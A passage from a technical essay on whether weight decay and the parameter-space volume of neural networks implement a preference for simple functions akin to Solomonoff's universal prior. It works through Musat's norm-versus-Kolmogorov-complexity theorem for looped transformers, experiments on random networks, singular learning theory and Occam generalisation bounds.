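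$$K(f)\le k\log_2 k+O(k)$$

where $O(k)$ stands for terms that grow no faster than $k$. Larger weights only raise the norm, so the same inequality holds with $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$ in place of $k$. A function with a long shortest program therefore can't have a small norm. (Musat also uses this description of the network to bound its test error.)

### From a program to a network

The other half has to fit a program into as few weights as possible. Musat stores the program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero, because a weight on a fixed grid can hold only a fixed number of bits in its value. Using one weight per bit would take a million weights for a million-bit program. For example, there are 560 ways to place three identical non-zero entries in a 4-by-4 table, so the choice of pattern holds about nine bits, or three per entry. With 1,000 entries in a 1,000-by-1,000 table, each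 entry holds about 11.4 bits.

The network also has to read its own table. It keeps two pointers, $r$ for the current row and $c$ for the current column. Each is a list of $b$ numbers in which one number is 1 and the others are 0. If $A$ is the $b$-by-$b$ table, with entries 0 or $\delta$, the network computes

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{b}\max\big(0,\;(Ac)_i+\delta r_i-\delta\big)$$

The product $Ac$ is the current column of the table. In the current row, $\delta r_i$ and $-\delta$ cancel, which leaves the entry. In every other row, subtracting $\delta$ makes the result zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. So $z$ is the entry at the two pointers. A few more weights per row and column move the pointers, and the network reads one entry per pass.

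The network writes these entries one after another into its context, the list of positions that holds its input and working memory. It then simulates a fixed Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. The machine recovers the program from the pattern and runs it on the input. The context serves as the tape and gains a position in every pass, so the tape never runs out. In each pass, two attention heads copy information from a position's neighbours and another makes the machine's state available at every position, which is enough to carry out one step. The simulator is the same for every program, so it adds a constant amount to the weight norm, which becomes negligible for long programs.

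### How long a program has to be

The figure of 50,000 weights is a leading-order estimate, and at a million bits Musat's construction is nowhere near it. For a program of $n$ bits, he uses a table with $b=n/(\log_2 n)^2$ rows and, to leading order,

$$k\approx\frac{n}{\log_2 n-4\log_2\log_2 n}$$

non-zero entries. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, this gives $b\approx2{,}500$ and $k\approx375{,}000$, and the reading circuit adds about 28,000 weights. A larger table would be more efficient. With 4,000 rows, about 117,000 entries have enough patterns, and the total including the reader is about 161,000, still without the simulator. Even at a trillion bits, Musat's formula gives twice as many entries as $n/\log_2 n$.

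The step size matters even more. Table entries have size $\delta$, but the reader also has $9b+9$ weights of size 1, each of which adds $1/\delta^2$ units to the squared norm. That is one unit per weight if the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, but about a million on a grid with spacing $2^{-10}$. On that grid, the reader for a million-bit program adds roughly 24 billion units. With Musat's choice of table size, the table would add more to the norm than the reader only for programs longer than about $2^{9,000,000}$ bits. Other designs would do better, but the theorem guarantees very little about programs of realistic length unless the grid is coarse.

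The effect of the choice of programming language also disappears only in the limit. Musat's ratio tends to 1 whichever language defines $K$, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable choice of universal machine can give the universal prior any form on sequences of any given finite length.

### Compression and the strength of the penalty

Suppose a learner minimises

$$\ell(f)+\lambda\,\mathcal{N}(f)$$

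where $\ell(f)$ is the number of bits needed to state the training data given $f$, and $\mathcal{N}(f)$ is the smallest $\|\theta\|_p^p$ that computes $f$. The universal prior would instead lead to minimising $C(f)=\ell(f)+K(f)$, the total description length. Musat shows that the two solutions compress the data equally well in the limit, meaning that the ratio of their total description lengths tends to 1, if

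$$\lambda\sim\delta^{-p}\log_2 C(f^*)$$

where $f^*$ is the function with the shortest total description. They need not be the same function.

Multiplying the norm by a logarithm compensates for the logarithm in the theorem. For example, if $\delta=1$ and the shortest total description is a million bits long, then $\lambda=19.9$. A function with $K(f)=500{,}000$ has a norm of about 26,400 to leading order, so its penalty is 526,000, which is only 5% too high. A function with $K(f)=1{,}000$ gets a penalty of 2,000, twice the correct value, but the extra 1,000 bits are only 0.1% of the million-bit total.

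The learner can't know $C(f^*)$ in advance, and Musat calls the calibration an oracle condition. But only the logarithm of $C(f^*)$ matters, so a rough guess is enough. Guessing ten million bits instead of one million makes the penalty 17% too strong, and to leading order the resulting description is at most 17% longer than the shortest one.

However, $\lambda$ must grow with the task, because with a fixed $\lambda$, memorising noise eventually lowers the total of loss and penalty. Leaving $n$ random labels unexplained adds $n$ bits to the loss. Storing them in the weights adds about $\lambda n/\log_2 n$ to the penalty, which is less than $n$ once $n>2^\lambda$. With $\lambda=20$, that happens at about a million labels. The universal prior doesn't have this problem, because storing $n$ random bits takes a program of about $n$ bits, however large $n$ is.

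On a fine grid, the calibrated penalty is also far stronger than those used in practice. With a spacing of $2^{-10}$, it corresponds to $\lambda'\approx29$ million for a loss summed over all examples, compared with 100 for a Gaussian prior of width 0.1. A single weight of size 1 then adds about 21 million bits to the penalty, so on a task of a million bits the best solution would probably ignore the data.

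### The optimum and what training can find

Musat's results concern the smallest norm among all networks of any width that compute a function. The first version of his paper proves that no algorithm can compute this minimum, because such an algorithm would also give $K$ to within a logarithmic factor, which no algorithm can do. The same applies to the revised theorem.

This weakens the original appeal of the explanation, which was that weight decay would approximate, with little computation, an ideal that no algorithm can reach. In looped networks, no algorithm can find the exact minimum norm for every function either. Gradient descent must therefore miss the minimum for some functions, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. It could still come close on the functions that matter in practice, but someone would have to show that separately.

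The networks in the proof are also hard to train. Their weights lie on a grid and their attention switches abruptly between positions, so gradients provide little guidance. Training can remain difficult even with a smoother objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* reports that standard optimisers, starting from random weights, failed to find the simple solution that its description-length objective favoured.

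### Looping in real transformers

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can loop by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought), because each symbol it writes becomes part of its next input. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can use chain of thought to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. The context window (the recent text that the network can use) must be long enough to hold the part of the tape that the machine uses, but not the whole computation.

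Their construction uses the window as a queue. At each step the network reads and removes the oldest symbol, then writes a new one at the end. If the Turing machine leaves a symbol unchanged, the network copies it to the end. Simulating $t$ steps on $s$ cells of tape requires writing on the order of $t\cdot s$ symbols. The weights stay the same for longer inputs, but the positional encoding, which marks how far apart two symbols are, has to change with the length of the window.

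Musat thinks his theorem extends to most looped architectures that can compute anything a Turing machine can. The reader in his construction keeps its pointers in the network's internal values. A chain-of-thought model discards those values after writing each symbol, so for that case he suggests writing the pointers in binary, with small circuits to convert them.

Whether a standard transformer is powerful enough depends on details such as its type of attention and numerical precision. Musat, like Li and Wang, uses hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position, or averages over ties. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every position some share of the attention. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study softmax transformers that round all calculations to a fixed number of digits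 and use rotary encoding, a common way to mark positions by angles. They prove that no single network of this kind can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with chain of thought, because the rounded angles eventually repeat and very small attention shares round to zero.

Exact arithmetic only partly solves this. Qiao and colleagues show that if a softmax transformer has $L$ layers and its input has $n$ symbols, changing one symbol other than the last changes the output scores by at most a constant times

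$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

On very long inputs, changing one digit therefore barely affects the scores, even when it changes the correct answer. A network that must choose each output symbol by a fixed margin would fail on such inputs.

These limits apply to inputs of unbounded length and may not matter at realistic lengths. In the constructions of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits needed for the attention shares grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps or of the memory used. For a trillion steps, that double logarithm is about 5.3.

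Musat allows exact fractions for all values except the weights. His construction makes little use of this, since nearly all its values are 0, 1 or $\delta$. It depends more on hard attention. The theorem doesn't apply to networks that don't loop, and for those he refers readers to the results on circuits and logical formulas.

### Why the weights need fixed precision

With real-valued weights, the norm needn't grow with $K$, because a single weight between 0 and 1 can hold a program of any length in its binary digits. One weight could even hold infinitely many digits, with the $n$-th digit equal to 1 exactly when the $n$-th program eventually stops. No program can compute those digits, but a network could read them off. Musat cites a result by Siegelmann and Sontag that networks with real-valued weights can compute functions that no program can. Such a function has infinite Kolmogorov complexity,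 but the network that computes it has a finite weight norm.

Real hardware rules this out, because it stores every weight in a limited number of bits. But training usually uses floating-point numbers, which are much more closely spaced near zero than the points on Musat's even grid. bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent positive values of about $10^{-38}$ and smaller, and the square of such a weight adds practically nothing to an L2 penalty. The theorem requires every non-zero weight to add at least $\delta^p$ to the penalty, and in floating point this minimum exists but is too small to matter.

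### Counting weights and shrinking them

The right-hand side of the theorem doesn't contain $p$. In the limit, nearly all of the norm in the construction comes from weights of size exactly $\delta$, and each of these adds 1 to $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$ whatever $p$ is, so all the norms in this setting amount to counting non-zero weights. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an L2 penalty, and hence weight decay, to an L1 penalty or a direct count.

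In other networks, the L2 norm, the L1 norm and the count of nonzero weights can change in different ways. For example, splitting one weight evenly between two parallel paths can reduce the L2 penalty, but it leaves the L1 norm unchanged and raises the count.

Trained networks usually have few weights at exactly zero, and the rest vary widely in size. For example, a million weights with a root mean square of 0.025, on a grid of spacing $2^{-10}$ between −1 and 1, have a squared norm of about 655 million in units of $\delta^2$. The bound on program length is then about 19 billion bits, even without its lower-order terms, whereas listing the weights takes 11 million bits. Halving every weight would divide the squared norm by four and the bound by slightly more than four, but would usually leave nearly all the weights non-zero.

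In such a network, weight decay mostly makes non-zero weights smaller, whereas the theorem is about how few non-zero weights a function needs. To use the theorem, one would first have to show that a network trained with weight decay still works after one deletes most of its weights and rounds the rest coarsely.

### What the revision changed

Musat posted the first version of his paper in May 2026, and the revision is dated November 2026. The first version used one weight for each bit of the program and described a network in about $3\log_2 k$ bits for each of its $k$ non-zero weights. For a million-bit program, the resulting bounds only place the smallest number of non-zero weights between about 23,000 and a million, ignoring constants. That version also gave an example of a network that stores a permutation of 1,000 items, which takes about 8,500 bits to describe, in the positions of 1,000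 weights. The revision stores whole programs this way, so the upper and lower bounds now agree to leading order.

The first version also claimed that weight decay induces a prior that matches Solomonoff's universal prior up to a polynomial factor. Its appendix argues only for a much weaker result, that the exponents match up to a logarithmic factor. A string with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a universal prior probability of about $2^{-1000}$, but under the weaker result the induced prior could give it anything from about $2^{-1000}$ to about $2^{-100}$, again leaving out constants.

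Even this weaker argument fails. It gives each network with $k$ non-zero weights a prior weight of $2^{-k}$ and assumes that the first term dominates the sum over all $k$. But there are roughly $k^k$ different networks with $k$ non-zero weights, so the terms grow with $k$. For $k=1{,}000$, the networks' combined prior weight is about $500^{1000}$, or $10^{2699}$. The sum is therefore infinite, and the prior can't be normalised. The revision points out that this is true of any prior that falls exponentially with the smallest norm, however fast it falls.

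In the revision, Musat claims a connection with the universal prior only for optima. He says the full distributions over functions appear unlikely to match, partly because very large networks with independently drawn weights almost always either have large norms or never produce any output.

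## Simplicity by volume of parameters instead of smallest norm

The results on circuits and programs concern the smallest weights that compute a function. A learner could also favour a function because many different settings of the weights compute it. These two preferences can favour opposite functions, though people often treat them as the same. For example, suppose a network ignores its input, has ten weights that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if any weight is 1. It outputs "always 0" only when all the weights are 0, which is also the setting with the smallest norm, so minimising the norm selects "always 0". The other 1,023 of the 1,024 settings give "always 1", so drawing the weights at random produces that function 99.9% of the time.

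### The prior over functions

The prior over functions is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of the weights, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the weights $\theta$ compute $f$ and 0 otherwise. The integral is the volume of the region of weight space where the weights compute $f$, weighted by $p$. Bayes' rule leaves the ratios of these probabilities unchanged among functions that fit the training data perfectly, so the functions that are more probable under the prior are also more probable under the posterior.

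Random programs show why volume might favour simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues define the universal prior as the fraction of random programs whose output starts with a given string. Suppose the machine reads a 20-bit program and then no further. Of all 100-bit strings, $2^{80}$ begin with this program, a fraction of $2^{-20}$. Each extra bit in the program halves this fraction, which explains the halving in Solomonoff's prior. Something similar can happen in a network. For example, if a ReLU unit stays at zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. A function that leaves many weights free takes up more volume than one that depends on the exact value of every weight.

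For programs, this relation is a theorem by Levin, which *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) restates. If $P_U(x)$ is the probability that a random program outputs $x$ and stops, then $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 P_U(x)$ up to a constant that depends only on the machine.

For networks, only half of this carries over:

$$K(f)\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c$$

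The proof gives every function an ideal code based on its probability $P(f)$. A program that contains a description of the network and of $p(\theta)$ can work out these probabilities, rebuild the code and decode $f$. The constant $c$ covers that description. A function with a large volume is therefore simple, but the inequality doesn't imply that a simple function has a large volume. For example, it holds for a network that can compute only straight lines, where every other function, however simple, has zero volume.

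### Random networks on seven bits

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior over functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a string of 128 output bits, one for each possible input, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and used tanh, which smoothly squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers drew the weights 100 million times from a Gaussian, with a parameter $\sigma_w$ that sets its spread, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

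They used a Lempel-Ziv measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. This measure, which is related to the method behind ZIP files, counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string of answers from left to right. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as this measure increased.

How steeply a function's probability falls with its complexity matters a great deal, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the functions of complexity $K$ have a total probability proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha=1$, the growth in number cancels the fall in probability, so every complexity is equally likely. With $\alpha=0.9$, functions of complexity 100 have a total probability 512 times that of functions of complexity 10.

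At $\sigma_w=1$ the bias towards simple functions roughly offset the greater number of complex ones, so random networks produced both about equally often. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at $\sigma_w=8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions were so numerous that nearly all random networks computed one.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w=8$. The $\sigma_w=1$ networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks found more complex ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

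Changing $\sigma_w$ doesn't change the architecture, so this is better evidence than a correlation across different networks. But changing $\sigma_w could affect training as well as the prior, so Mingard and colleagues also tried to use the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, that is about 4% for a function with 5% errors and one in a hundred million for a function with 25% errors. They multiplied the measured prior at each complexity by this probability, averaged over the five functions with the fewest errors. The result matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of $\sigma_w$ and several targets.

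Larger tanh networks showed a similar pattern when trained on small sets of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), with test error increasing as $\sigma_w$ was raised. Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the full prediction for these networks, so they relied on the resemblance to the seven-bit case.

The experiments don't show that a network's prior matches the universal prior. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that calling a network's prior a proxy for Solomonoff's is neither useful nor clearly meaningful, because it contains restrictive assumptions of its own. The Lempel-Ziv complexity measure can also miss simple structure, such as the binary digits of $\pi$, which a short program generates but in which the measure finds hardly any pattern. Finally, a table of 128 bits describes any of the functions tested, while the constant $c$ in the theoretical bound has to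 cover a description of the whole network and probably exceeds 128 bits. If so, the bound doesn't constrain the prior over seven-bit functions, and the steep prior found in experiments still needs an explanation.

### Activation functions and depth

The prior of ReLU networks barely changed with $\sigma_w$. In networks without biases, this is because scaling every weight by the same positive factor never changes the sign of the output.

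*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes an argument, building on 2024 work by Teney and colleagues, that the preference for simple functions comes from the ReLU activation. On this view, ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The seven-bit experiments partly support this argument, because the activation function affected the results. But tanh networks with $\sigma_w=1$ had nearly the same prior as ReLU networks, so ReLU can't be the only source of the preference.

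Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, studies the effect of depth in a model that has no weights at all. Each layer has $k$ nodes, and each node computes a random Boolean function of all $k$ nodes in the layer below. For $k=2$ there are 16 possible functions of the two inputs $a$ and $b$, and their exact probabilities are:

| Function of the inputs | One node | One layer added | Three layers added |
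|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 6.3% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| $a$ | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The reason is that an extra layer resamples the truth table, the list of answers to all $2^k$ inputs. Each input gets its new answer from a random entry of the old table, so if the old table had $i$ ones, the new answer is 1 with probability $i/2^k$. The number of ones therefore changes at random from layer to layer until it reaches 0 or $2^k$, where it stays.

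Before that happens, the drift makes every number of ones about equally likely. This favours lopsided tables, because there are fewer of them. With $k=4$, only 16 functions have a single 1 in their table, while 12,870 have eight. If both groups are equally likely, each function in the smaller group is about 800 times as probable as each function in the larger one. At a depth of around $2^k$ layers, "always true" and "always false" come to dominate the distribution.

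Fink claims that depth drives the outputs towards algorithmic probability, the distribution that random programs would produce. This is true only if simplicity means having a lopsided truth table. In the table above, copying $a$ is exactly as probable as XOR. With seven inputs, Fink's measure assigns 131 bits both to the function that returns the first bit and to a patternless function that is true for half of its inputs. The model does show that a preference for one kind of simple function can arise without small weights.

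Depth had the opposite effect in the tanh networks trained on images, where more layers increased the test error at large $\sigma_w$. The effects probably differ because the random Boolean machine loses information. Once two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, they also produce the same values in every later layer. In tanh networks with large weights, small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer.

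### Volume as a description length

Even without a link to programs, volume limits how badly a Bayesian learner can predict. Suppose a network outputs a probability for each label. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a region of weight space with volume $V$, updates it by Bayes' rule after every example, and averages the predictions of all the settings. Pick any setting $\theta^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities agree with those of $\theta^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. After $n$ examples, the total losses in bits satisfy

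$$\text{loss of the learner}\;\le\;\text{loss of }\theta^*+n\varepsilon+\log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}$$

The bound holds because each setting in $V_\varepsilon$ gives the observed labels at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $\theta^*$ gives them. These settings make up a share $V_\varepsilon/V$ of the prior, so the learner's average probability for the labels is at least $(V_\varepsilon/V)\,2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times their probability under $\theta^*$. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

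If one setting in a million behaves like $\theta^*$, the last term is 20 bits, and the bound includes it only once, not once per example. A learner with the universal prior has a bound of the same form, with the length of a program in place of the logarithm, so the volume term acts as a description length for the function. The examples don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound also covers a learner that trains on one kind of data and is then given another. This requires $V_\varepsilon$ to include only settings that agree with $\theta^*$ on all inputs, which usually makes $V_\varepsilon$ smaller.

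Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters, describes how this kind of volume shrinks as the required match gets closer. If the data come from a fixed distribution, the volume of settings whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ for small $\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model and can be much smaller in a network.

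For example, suppose the correct output is always zero and two weights lie between −1 and 1. Take inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and squared error as the loss. The bits needed to specify a good enough setting are then:

| Model | Average loss | Bits at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ | Bits at $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1x+w_2$ | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 13.6 | 26.9 | 1 |
| $w_1x$, with $w_2$ unused | $w_1^2$ | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1/2 |
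| $w_1w_2x$ | $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 4.2 | 9.9 | 1/2 |

All three models have two weights, but in the last two the correct function needs only one effective parameter. In the product model, either weight can be near zero, which makes the volume even larger.

Relating volumes to program lengths would require translating networks into programs and programs into networks. The first is easier, because a program can simulate a network to any precision. For the second, a network must be able to run programs stored in some of its weights, whatever values the remaining weights take. A transformer that uses chain of thought can run programs, but nobody seems to have shown that it can do so regardless of its remaining weights. *Simple versus Short* warns against assuming any basic connection between the Bayesian preference for simple functions and a simple notion of description length until someone proves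 one.

Circuits may be easier to match with networks than programs are, since neither circuits nor ordinary networks loop. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* introduces slides from a talk by Kaarel Hänni on work with Dmitry Vaintrob. They claim that Bayesian learning with neural networks, however large the network, has a circuit prior, so a function with a small circuit would take little training data to learn. The result holds for certain ways of scaling the weight distribution with network size, and the post mentions "various other important caveats".

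The parity of 1,000 bits shows how strong this would be. A circuit of about 4,000 AND, OR and NOT gates computes it, and about 102,000 bits are enough to specify any circuit of that size. If the prior divided its probability equally among all such circuits, a Bayesian learner's total loss on this function would stay below about 102,000 bits. Over ten million examples, that is at most about 0.01 bits per example, even though the learner would see only a tiny fraction of the $2^{1000}$ possible inputs.

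### Short programs with small volumes

A function can have a small volume and still have a short description. Copying a string of bits from input to output takes a very short program, but a fully connected network has to learn the copying separately for each position. If a tenth of all weight settings handle a given position correctly, independently of the rest, then a fraction of $10^{-100}$ handles 100 positions. The volume term is then 332 bits, and it grows with the length of the string while the program stays the same. One argument for equating volume with simplicity is that nearly every weight matters in a small-volume function, so writing out all the weights may be the shortest way to describe it. This overlooks descriptions that don't involve the network, such as the copying program.

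Every odd number ends in 1 in binary. When a fully connected network is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd examples, nothing favours copying the last bit over always outputting 1, so the network tends to fail on even numbers.

Changing the architecture can fix particular cases. If all positions share the same weights, copying 100 bits is no harder than copying one. Functions that repeat a step at every position then have a large volume, but functions computed by other short programs may still have tiny volumes. If every circuit for a function is larger than the network, the function has zero volume, however short its program.

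### Local search

A Bayesian posterior covers all of weight space, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. However much volume a solution has, gradient descent can find it only if a sequence of small improvements leads there. The standard example is parity. In the discussion of the circuit-prior result, someone asked whether it implies that a stack of ordinary layers can learn the parity of 1,000 bits. The short answer was that it can with Bayesian learning but not with gradient descent.

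Mingard and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier comparison, across many datasets and architectures, in which SGD found each function about as often as random sampling would. Their own seven-bit experiments gave similar results. A plausible reason is that gradient descent reaches a function from more starting points when that function occupies a larger volume of parameter space.

Both findings can be right. On the tasks in those comparisons, most starting points may have had an easy path to the functions with the largest volume. Experiments with small networks or small training sets can't show whether this remains true for large models. It is also unclear whether exact Bayesian learning would predict as well as SGD in large networks. This is hard to test by sampling, because a sampler in a large network may stay near the first good fit it finds for any realistic amount of time.

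Intermediate goals can make up for some of the limits of local search. The same discussion reports that gradient descent works when networks learn to output the parities of small groups of bits along with the parity of the whole input. When a network learned 16-bit parity this way, its early layers first learned parities of four and eight bits, which the network then combined. The path to a solution thus affects which functions a network learns, but volume in weight space contains no information about that path.

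### Independent weights in looped networks

Musat shows that the most obvious way to build a prior resembling the universal one from looped networks fails, even though these networks seem the best candidates because they can run any program. He draws every weight of a looped transformer independently from the same distribution on a fixed grid, and lets the network grow without limit. The distribution may change as the network grows. The outcome depends on $\mu$, the expected number of non-zero weights.

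If $\mu$ grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. The chance of drawing fewer than half the expected number of non-zero weights is at most $4/\mu$, or 0.1% for $\mu=4{,}000$.

If $\mu$ stays finite, nearly every network produces no output. To produce any, a network needs at least one neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero connection to the output controls. With $d$ weights, the probability of this is at most $2\mu^2/d$, which is one in 50,000 for 100 non-zero weights among a billion.

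The universal prior behaves differently, because it gives every finite program a fixed positive probability.

Musat's result undermines the idea that random networks favour simple functions because small norms are common, but not the idea that they favour them because many parameter settings compute the same simple function. A network with a huge norm can still compute a simple function, and if enough such networks do, that function has a large volume. Musat leaves open whether distributions with unlimited $\mu$ give a useful prior over functions, and what happens if the size of the network is itself random.

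### What weight decay changes

In the volume picture, networks can prefer simple functions without weight decay, and Mingard and colleagues set out to explain how they generalise without explicit regularisation. An L2 penalty adds a Gaussian prior over the weights, which gets narrower as the penalty gets stronger.

For tanh networks, a narrower weight distribution favours simple functions more strongly over the range of $\sigma_w$ that Mingard and colleagues tested. This fits the claim that small weights mean simple functions. But they varied the initial weights, not the strength of weight decay, so the experiment only suggests what decay would do. For ReLU networks, the width of the distribution hardly affects which labels a random network gives, but it does affect how confident the network is. In a ReLU network with ten layers of weights and no biases, shrinking every weight by a tenth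 leaves every label unchanged but reduces the outputs to 35% of their size. The usual training loss is lower when the network is more confident in correct labels, so weight decay favours functions that can separate the classes clearly with small weights.

Minimising the penalised loss also leads to a part of weight space that random draws almost never reach. If a million weights each have a standard deviation of 0.1, their squares add up to 10,000 on average, and nearly every draw comes within 50 of that total. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, where the density is highest but there is hardly any volume. If Gaussian noise of the right size were added to every gradient step, the weights would instead sample from the posterior, given enough time. The noise in SGD has a different form, so ordinary training with weight decay lies somewhere between minimising the norm and sampling.

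The two accounts often favour the same functions, because both count a function as simpler when it uses fewer weights. An unused weight adds nothing to the norm if it is zero, and nothing to the volume term if it is free. The accounts differ on the weights a function does use, because an L2 penalty does not depend on how precise those weights have to be. Suppose one function needs 100 weights to be within 0.01 of 0.1, and another needs them to be within 0.001. The penalty is practically the same for both, but under a Gaussian prior of width 0.1 the first function has about $10^{100}$ times as much volume.

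## What a preference for simple functions guarantees about test error

The fourth premise of the argument for weight decay is that simple functions that fit the training data also predict new data well. Part of this premise is a theorem, but the theorem holds for any definition of simplicity fixed before seeing the data, even an absurd one. It therefore does not explain why the definition built into a neural network should suit real tasks.

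### The Occam bound

If a code gives each hypothesis a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, then the values of $2^{-b}$ for all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, where $b$ is the length of a hypothesis's string. This is because a sequence of fair coin flips starts with a particular $b$-bit string with probability $2^{-b}$, and it can start with at most one of the strings.

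A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ independent random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the hypothesis has a $b$-bit description, this probability is at most $\delta\,2^{-b}$ whenever its error exceeds

$$\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

These probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all hypotheses. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits all the examples has an error no larger than this value, a result called the Occam bound.

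For example, a circuit with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 gates, each an AND, OR or NOT, takes about 284,000 bits to describe. Each gate needs 1.6 bits for its type and 13.4 bits for the source of each of its two inputs, since there are 11,000 inputs and gates to choose from. If the circuit fits 20 million random examples, its error is at most about 1%, even though 20 million is a negligible fraction of the $2^{1000}$ possible inputs. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to one in a billion takes only 1,600 more examples.

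The number of examples needed depends on the code used to describe the circuit as well as on the circuit itself. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, so a code can leave out the numbering. This saves about 118,000 bits and lowers the requirement to 11.5 million examples. Neither figure accounts for the computing time needed to find the circuit.

A function's description has to be shorter than the labels to give a useful guarantee. Storing $m$ binary labels takes $m$ bits, and a description of that length gives an error bound of 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. To bring the bound below 50%, the description must use fewer than 0.72 bits per example.

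If the hypothesis makes some mistakes on the training data, a similar argument shows that its test error exceeds its training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This falls much more slowly as $m$ grows. For the same circuit, keeping the gap below 1% takes about a billion examples instead of 20 million.

### Any code gives the same guarantee

The proof requires only that the probabilities $2^{-b}$ add up to at most 1 and that the code was chosen without looking at the data. If the code could depend on the data, one could give a one-bit description to whatever function happened to fit. The proof still works if the code gives short descriptions to functions that nobody would call simple.

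The bound does not require the functions to be simple in any natural sense. If we choose a patternless function $g$ in advance and replace every circuit's answer $c(x)$ with $c(x)$ XOR $g(x)$, which flips the answer wherever $g(x)=1$, each new function has a 284,000-bit description in a code that has $g$ built in. If one of these functions fits 20 million examples, its error is also at most about 1%.

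Ebtekar and colleagues show that the other standard tools of learning theory have the same property. The VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of functions can produce, doesn't change if one XORs every function in the class with the same fixed function. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over functions chosen before training with one chosen after it, and transforming both in the same way leaves the bound unchanged. These tools measure how many functions a learner could have chosen, but not whether it prefers the right ones.

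Natural and unnatural codes differ in whether a short description will fit the data. With random labels, the chance that some circuit of this size fits 20 million distinct examples is below $2^{-19{,}000{,}000}$, and the same is true of the circuits XORed with $g$. If people find that small circuits fit real data and that small circuits XORed with $g$ don't, this is a fact about the data, and the Occam bound takes it as given.

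### Replacing the code length by a weight norm

Musat applies this kind of bound to looped transformers. Let $k=\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$ be the weight norm in units of the smallest non-zero weight, where $\delta$ is now the spacing of the grid. Since a network with norm $k$ has a description of about $k\log_2 k$ bits, a network that fits all $m$ examples has an error below

$$\frac{k\log_2 k+Ck+\ln(1/\epsilon)}{m}$$

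with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, for some constant $C$. The network must also halt on every input, a condition that no algorithm can check in general. The total number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network with a small norm gets the same guarantee as a small network with that norm.

If we ignore $C$, a network with $k=1{,}000$ needs about a million examples for an error of 1%. The guarantee is much weaker for a network with many larger weights. For the earlier example of a million weights with a root mean square of 0.025, the formula requires about 1.9 trillion examples, while the plain Occam bound, applied to a list of the weights, requires about 760 million.

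An older line of work uses the norm without any grid. Take a linear model that scores an input by $w\cdot x$, where the weights have norm at most $B$ and the inputs have a root-mean-square length of $R$. If changing the score by 1 changes the loss by at most 1, then the largest gap between test and training loss, over all such $w$, is on average at most

$$\frac{2BR}{\sqrt m}$$

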